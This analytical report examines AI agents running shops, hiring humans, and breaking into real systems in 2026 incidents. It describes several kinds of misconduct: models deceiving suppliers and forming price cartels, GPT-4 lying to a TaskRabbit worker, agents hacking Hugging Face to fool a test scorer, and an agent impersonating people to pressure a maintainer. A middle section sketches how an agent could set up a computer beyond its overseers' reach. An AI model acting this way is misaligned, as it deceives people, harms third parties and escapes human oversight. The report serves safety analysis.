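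The agents could see only a customer's name in Slack, so some customers created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No one received a laptop, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

Another episode shows how much an agent depended on the people behind it. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and one evening its staff did not respond for a while as customers asked for their money. The agent acting as chief executive could not pay anyone. It wrote at length in its notes, in capital letters, about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many pointless tasks. Andon Labs did not see this or any other agent refuse to be shut down or try to get around its limits.

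### The second phase

In a December follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic reported that the shop had improved a good deal. It had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had given the agent better tools:

- The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- It had software for keeping track of customers, suppliers and orders.
- It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times.
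- It could collect payment before it ordered anything.

Anthropic also made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers itself, so that it would always check with a person first.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also made arithmetic errors. One of its messages put the shop $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target after earning $2,649.20, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic thought the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, and reasonably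 pointed out that the manager and the shopkeeper were the same underlying model and shared the same blind spots. A third agent that only designed and ordered branded merchandise worked better.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London, but it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools, instructions and procedures also changed, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had begun to tire of haggling.

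They moved on to other tricks. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them $10 an hour to act as its security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this, then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to reverse it.

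Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had also shown the agents a forged board document suspending the chief executive's powers, and the agents accepted it and gave everything away.

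### Vending-Bench and its scores

The simulation gives a cleaner comparison because every model faces the same set-up. In Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may fail, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five or six runs. The table gives results for late September 2026 from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also includes an older model that led in February.

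| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Just over $8,000 |

The top score nearly doubled in about seven months, but it is still only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, a figure repeated on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The estimate may be too high, since it was calculated from about $206 a day for 302 days and no person has achieved it. Even so, the gap is relevant to the embodiment objection, because the simulation requires no physical work and the models' lack of hands therefore can't explain their shortfall.

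Some of the money came from cheating. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier test where several models competed at one location, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law but later proposed similar schemes. Dishonesty did not always go with higher profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that model more honest than its predecessors and worse at the test, but Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and made less than Opus 5.

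These suppliers are simulated, and a model might behave better towards real ones. Even so, the change since 2025 is striking. Claudius failed because it gave customers whatever they asked for, while Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs. For anyone worried about loss of control, an agent that pursues its target at other people's expense is more troubling than one that gives in to customers too easily.

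### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop to the public. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson (posting as lukaspetersson) explained in *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* that vending machines had become "too easy for them now", which seems overstated given the $63,000 estimate. The new agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card, and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month.

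Luna chose the name, Andon Market, and the stock of books, candles, games and prints. It advertised for staff on a job site, interviewed candidates by video call and hired two. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not at first tell candidates that their only boss would be an AI, and that it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. It then got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

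The mistakes since then have been mostly clerical. Luna ordered too many candles, left off price tags, and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, though the shop sells no tea, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

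Luna predicted a profit within three months. In *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders correctly told the local television station KTVU that this was unlikely. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed the judgment that the shop was losing money fast. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, and a human manager might not have made a profit selling candles and board games there either.

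The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm has produced better evidence about physical knowledge. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, as Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts. When the staff told it they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for such purchases. Both businesses were still struggling to make a profit in August, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

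### Which failures came from having no body

Only some of these failures have anything to do with bodies, and they are not the ones that lost the most money.

| Failure | Likely cause | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Could not restock, deliver or make coffee | No body | Unchanged, but people do it for pay |
| Eggs without a stove, canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Weak grasp of a physical place | Still happening in 2026 |
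| Metal cubes sold below cost | No cost data and no habit of checking | Largely gone with better tools and procedures |
| Discounts and giveaways | Eagerness to please, which customers exploited | Rarer at Anthropic, but reporters emptied a machine in late 2025 |
| MacBooks for $5 | Software that could not tell two users apart | Easy to prevent, according to Andon Labs |
| Invented tea orders and a made-up payment account | False statements, left unchecked | Still happening in 2026 |
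| Forgotten schedules and policies | Poor memory over long periods | Still happening in 2026 |

The eggs are the sceptic's strongest example. Anyone who had stood in that kitchen would have known that it had no stove. But Mona could have got the same information from a list of the equipment, so part of the problem is that nobody provided one or that Mona did not request it. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the oven suggestion, because warnings about heating whole eggs are common in print. As in the robot tests, the model had the general fact but did not apply it to the particular place.

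A follower of Dreyfus might also cite the $1 Cybertruck as support. People know without working it out that nobody sells a truck for a dollar, and Dreyfus would attribute that to living in a world where things matter to us. That is a fair description of what the agent lacked in 2025, but tools and checking routines removed most of the absurd prices without anyone giving Claudius a body or a need for money. The memory failures, in which it lost track of its own decisions over months, have been more persistent.

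### The sceptic's reading

Noor Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism about the first phase, thought it showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the company that set it up. A more careful sceptic would point to how much people contributed. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, signed the lease, sorted out the permits, employed the staff, paid the refunds and blocked the worst purchases. Customers warned the agents about onion law and bad discounts. Without all these people, Claudius would have gone bankrupt quickly or never opened. On this reading, the experiments show people running a shop with an unreliable assistant.

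The obvious reply is that every shopkeeper relies on wholesalers, staff and lawyers, and that what counts is who makes the decisions. This reply holds for the physical labour. Claudius could not lift a can, but it could ask for labour at an hourly rate, and people put the cans in the refrigerator. Luna went further and found its own staff through an ordinary job advertisement. A system without a body can clearly get physical things done, at least when somebody gives it money and the law supports it.

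The reply does not work for judgement. When people stopped the MacBook sale or cancelled the happy hour, they were correcting the agent, and an agent that needs this every week is not running the business on its own. The sceptic is right about this for the agents of 2025, and mostly right for Luna and Mona. But these failures show a lack of competence, which can improve, as the Vending-Bench scores have, and they don't support the claim that competence needs a body. A separate obstacle is that an agent cannot legally sign a lease or be an employer, so somebody has to do these things for it in their own name. A person who wanted to misuse an agent would be willing to do that.

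These agents have shown that they can spend money on goods, rent and wages, but they have hardly shown that they can earn it outside a simulation. This matters for the fear that an AI might gather resources of its own, as Bostrom's thesis about instrumental goals predicts. Anthropic itself raises that possibility, along with the nearer-term one that criminals could use such agents to finance their work. An agent that somebody has funded can do harm without earning anything. In 2025 the main safeguard was a rule that a person had to approve each purchase, which stopped the $5 MacBooks, but eight months later Andon Labs gave Luna a credit card.

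## AI systems that hire people to do physical tasks

An AI system that can pay people may not need a body to do physical tasks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crime and legal responsibility, makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that by hiring people, an agent gains every physical ability a person has, from driving cars to moving objects. If that is right, the action claim fails even if robots improve slowly. Andon Labs' shops come close to an example, though the company employs the staff and steps in when things go wrong. A harder test is whether an AI system can get a stranger to do a job.

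### The TaskRabbit test

The idea became famous through a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. *The TaskRabbit example*, by the Center, gives the transcript. One obstacle was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

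The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account required solving a CAPTCHA, so they instructed the model to hire a human to solve it. They supplied an account on TaskRabbit (a site for hiring people for odd jobs), the false name Mary Brown, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked what it specified and described each page to it in text.

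GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account within about fifteen minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to a copy of itself, which would have had the same problem. A researcher replaced this proposal with a written hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

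The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site presented another puzzle. This time the worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review, added a tip to a bill of about $28 and returned to the login page, where the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there.

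The model made up the lie, but the researchers came up with the plan, and the login failed. The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could hold a hiring conversation and would deceive someone to keep it going, although the false name it had been given pushed it toward deception. It is little evidence of whether the model would have thought of hiring anyone, because the researchers deliberately helped it past small obstacles to explore abilities just out of its reach. They dropped this kind of help in their later tests.

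Most people heard a different version of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the instructions, the card and the hint, though it did report that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then told television audiences that GPT-4 had failed a CAPTCHA, gone to a website for hiring people and duped a worker. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared Harari's version with the transcript and called his version wildly misleading. *Quanta* also corrected its own account of how the researchers had guided the model.

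*Quanta* argues that GPT-4's excuse was the most plausible next thing for "Mary Brown" to say, because the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor eyesight. That may well be how GPT-4 arrived at it, but the excuse still misled the worker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more careful than Harari about the researchers' part, but it concludes that the episode proved GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation. One friendly worker who had already taken the job is weak evidence for that. The job wasn't new either, since many people and companies already sold CAPTCHA solving, as Vice pointed out at the time.

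### RentAHuman

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks without a researcher in between. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent searches the listings, books someone and pays from its own digital wallet. Agents can also post jobs for people to apply for. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, and that the founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours.

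Such claims are about people offering to work. To study the jobs, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. Many listings were for more than one worker, so they also counted the places available.

| What was counted | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registered workers, two weeks after launch | 539,000 | The site's own claim |
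| Places for workers in the 303 listings | 12,049 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Places with a worker | 295 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Completed listings that recorded a worker | 2 | Mehta and Deshkumar |

Even the figure of 295 overstates the amount of physical work, because 194 of those places were in nine listings, mostly for social-media campaigns. Some jobs may have gone ahead without a record, since a requester can close a listing by hand. One of the researchers tested the process by applying for a job following an Instagram page, then followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

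There were too few jobs for the people who wanted them. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that within a week the job board had filled with people advertising for work. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that a $40 parcel pickup drew 30 applicants, yet nobody had completed it. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts that no agent contacted WIRED journalist Reece Rogers when he offered himself for $5 an hour. He then applied for jobs himself and had earned nothing after two days.

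It is harder to tell whether AI systems or people set the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through software connections rather than the website, and that one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. That is good evidence of automation, but a person can also write a program that posts jobs. The site's labels did not help, because they described the posters of all 99 listings as human.

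By 31 May the labels had become a little more informative. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings and kept the 779 that advertised a task. All but one of the 981 came from RentAHuman, and rival sites were nearly empty. Labels tied 72 of the 779 to an agent or bot, under only 20 names, and 676 to humans. Physical action was required in 48.5% of the 779 tasks and in 75% of the 72 tied to an agent or bot. More than half of the 779 were already cancelled, but YeckehZaare does not count these as failures because public listings do not show whether anyone did the work.

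Some of the listings do look like what the site promised. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a particular man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for a 3D design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think such posts are consistent with agents acting on their own but cannot rule out a person behind them. RentAHuman claims more substantial uses in its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by AI.

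Together, the independent studies are good evidence that many people will take orders from an unknown employer online, but they contain very little evidence of AI systems getting physical work done.

### Waymo's roadside helpers

The robotaxi company Waymo provides better evidence of completed tasks. Its cars cannot shut a door that a passenger leaves open. Brooks reports that Waymo pays people around $20 to close it through an app called Honk, which tow-truck drivers also use to find cars with more serious problems. He also describes agents whom passengers can call and remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way.

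Brooks cites the reliance on human helpers as a reason not to call Waymo's cars truly self-driving. He also describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, sometimes after asking staff to confirm that it was safe. Staff could not keep up with the requests, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks wonders whether helpers would come after an earthquake, when the phone network might be down and they would have their own safety to think about.

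He is right about autonomy, because a taxi driver would close the door. But the same fact can be read as a machine hiring a person to do what it can't. Waymo pays $20 to have the door shut, and the person who comes doesn't need to know how the car drives or where it is going. If the question is whether software can bring about physical effects, it matters that the door gets shut, whether or not the car counts as autonomous.

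The Waymo case shows that hiring people to fill a gap in a machine's abilities is cheap and ordinary, but not that an AI system could arrange this without a company behind it. Waymo has a bank account, contracts and lawyers, and Brooks does not say that the cars place the orders themselves.

### What limits hired help

An agent needs money and an identity to hire someone, and the researchers gave GPT-4 both. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to hire without an identity, and the checks on RentAHuman fall mainly on workers. YeckehZaare found that 241 of the 779 listings asked workers to prove who they were, while nobody verifies the labels that describe the requesters. The agent still needs a source of money. Melanie Mitchell doubts that machines will develop a drive for power, but she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they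 were only role-playing.

Cost does little to stop AI systems from hiring people for small jobs. The median price in February was $25 per worker, so the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its shop agent Luna would pay for 4,000 jobs. Delay can be a bigger obstacle, as it was when GPT-4's CAPTCHA expired.

Workers can also refuse jobs. Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. When the *Quanta* reporter hired a TaskRabbit worker to fill in a web form, the worker phoned her to check that she wasn't an AI. A phone call would have exposed GPT-4 in 2023, but Luna already interviews job candidates by video call. One refusal matters little when many people apply. A listing that paid people to open email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one asking for help with one-time passcodes drew 79.

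A report to the police or the site is more dangerous to an agent than a refusal, because a single report may be enough to stop it. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was screening listings, although seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. Better screening would help, but it would catch only jobs that look suspicious on their own.

The most persistent problem is checking the work. An agent has to rely on what the worker sends back. Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label in May, 41 asked for a photograph but only two asked for proof of location, and a photograph may be old or of the wrong place. The agent could hire a second worker to check on the first, but that roughly doubles the price and leaves it with two reports it cannot verify. GPT-4 gave its worker five stars and a tip before testing the last answer.

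### A computer in a rented room

Suppose an agent wants a computer that its overseers cannot switch off, because someone gave it that aim or because having one would help with another goal. It could rent server space online, but the provider might close the account, so it sets out to install its own machine in a rented room.

| Step | Who does it | What that person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a computer | A shop and a courier | The address |
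| Rent a room with power and internet | Somebody who signs for it | A believable use for the room |
| Unpack the computer and connect it | A worker hired for an hour | How to set up a computer |
| Enter a command that gives the agent control | The same worker or another | Which keys to press |
| Restart it after power cuts | Somebody nearby, for months | Little at first, though they may start to wonder |
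| Keep it running when people come to remove it | Somebody willing to resist them | That they are taking sides |

Most of these steps are ordinary errands. The fourth, typing in commands, might worry a careful worker because phone scammers ask people to do the same, but it also resembles routine technical support. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that such chains spread responsibility thinly, and here each person could truthfully say that they had done nothing unusual. The signature on the lease is harder to get because the signer becomes responsible for the room.

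The last step is different because a worker who finds the police at the door knows that the job is no longer an ordinary errand and has to decide whether to help. The agent could lie again, but the police could tell the worker what it is. Hired strangers are therefore most useful to an agent while nobody is opposing it. Once someone is, it needs helpers who believe in its cause or whom it can keep deceiving.

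Hiding a task's purpose also makes it harder for workers to spot problems. The staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm knew what the eggs were for, so they could warn their AI manager that the eggs would explode in the oven. A worker who knows only that a computer has to go in a room may plug it into a socket that switches off with the lights, photograph it running, and leave.

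## AI agents that entered real computer systems in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted without permission on real computer systems. The agents had no bodies, so the incidents are direct evidence on whether a system needs one to do unauthorised things. An agent that can break into other people's computers has less need to hire someone to set one up. The incidents also bear on the goal claim, because the agents took many steps that nobody had asked for.

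### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI had an agent research public medical spending as part of an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach, drawing on emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent broke in.

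The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare web portal read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to return. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The main consequences for people in Australia were an urgent review and a plan to move the portal's data to a better-protected site.

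Nobody stopped the agent, and the government did not detect the break-in. OpenAI found it only in August, while searching billions of past runs for misbehaviour. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

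OpenAI has said little about the agent's aim. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had not accepted "no" for an answer. The government published its review's recommendations in November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the *Guardian*. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what the agent was trying to do. Marles's assurance in September that the agent's dealings with three other government sites were "entirely normal" is hard to reconcile with its failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them.

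### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 8 July, OpenAI started a new round of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

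Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and some were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Stuck agents set up a shared message board and asked one another for help. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4 with the TaskRabbit worker, carried out the investigation with another non-profit, Redwood Research.

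Within about four hours of the first message, and before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

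The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Along the way, one agent took over a customer's program running at Modal, a cloud company. Others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

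Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It stopped the tests, quarantined the research model and delayed some training. The attack had mostly wound down by then because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

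The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often joined the group to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others wanted a solution to their own task, or access and credentials the group could share. The agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

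Some agents strayed from their own tasks, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Some ended their runs so that the others could see how the scorer responded. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

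This is the best-documented of the incidents, but the evidence is limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They covered only the days up to 13 July, which excludes the attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. Its instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding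 between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left the connection open.

The first organisation had the same name as one of the fictional targets. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online and took credentials from it, and it got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but it did not stop.

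In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained credentials from that computer and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

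This model had put unusual effort into publishing the package. It needed an account, which seemed to require a phone number, and it tried several ways to get money for one. These all failed, but it eventually managed without a number. It had reasoned early in the run that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged.

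In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

None of these runs ended because a victim noticed. Anthropic found them on 24 July, and the two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected anything. It concluded that no model had pursued "a goal of its own" and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is convincing for much of what happened, since the models had orders to attack and a false description of where they were, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder conclusion, and it was still arranging for METR to review the transcripts when it published.

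### The maintainer who refused

AISI's incident is the only one in which an agent targeted a particular person at length. Between 25 and 28 July, the Institute ran 122 trials in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten trials. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single trial.

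In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can use. A maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve changes from outsiders. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people to get them to run harmful code. A member of the public who suspected one file opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

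On the morning of 28 July, the Institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test computers. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The Institute found no resulting external harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some trials, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in some trials with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

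### Where the goals came from

These agents worked towards an outcome for hours or days, changed their methods when something blocked them, and adopted intermediate aims that nobody had given them, such as gaining access and collecting credentials. They had no hunger, pain or livelihood at stake. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence predicts this pattern. The agents that gave up their own runs also fit his remark that software has more reason to protect its goal than to protect any particular machine, though METR notes that some of them believed their own attempts were already spoiled. Dreyfus could still deny that the agents wanted anything, but the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

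Sceptics can answer that the tests gave the agents their aims. This is largely true of three of the incidents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to attack something. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The conditions were artificial too. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, they became over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. That figure is strong evidence about how an ordinary chatbot will behave in the near future.

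The goal claim still fails, because the usual argument for loss of control also starts from a goal that people supply. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing ExploitGym, but nobody told them to break into a company to find out how the test was marked. One of the METR investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can be useful for that. The reader may well be right, but people who fear loss of control have described this mechanism all along.

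The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on the test, because the agent's task was to look up health spending figures and it had no instruction to attack anything. It did far less damage than the Hugging Face agents, and the public knows about it mainly through the company responsible. It is only one case, but there are broadly similar ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

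Defenders of the goal claim can also reply that it is about goals in the physical world, whereas a flag is a piece of data. This is a fair point about the Hugging Face agents, which showed persistence and planning but no goals outside computers. It is weaker for the agent in the AISI trial. That agent's final goal was also a piece of data, but its immediate goal was to get a particular person to approve a change, and it altered its story when that person did not.

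### Who noticed, and how long it took

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos described the Hugging Face breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", one in which long-established security practice still decides the outcome (McKerchar, 2026). On that view the incidents are reassuring because people found the agents and shut them down, but the record is mixed.

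| Incident | When it took place | Who found it | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | About eight weeks |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Six days for Hugging Face, ten for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April onwards | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Over two months |
| AISI's trials | 25–28 July | AISI's network monitoring | Three days |

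People stopped the agents mid-run only in the AISI trials and, in part, at Hugging Face. In the other cases the runs finished, and the developers discovered the break-ins weeks or months later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In July OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. It says that the system it had by late August, which it had improved using lessons from the attack, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

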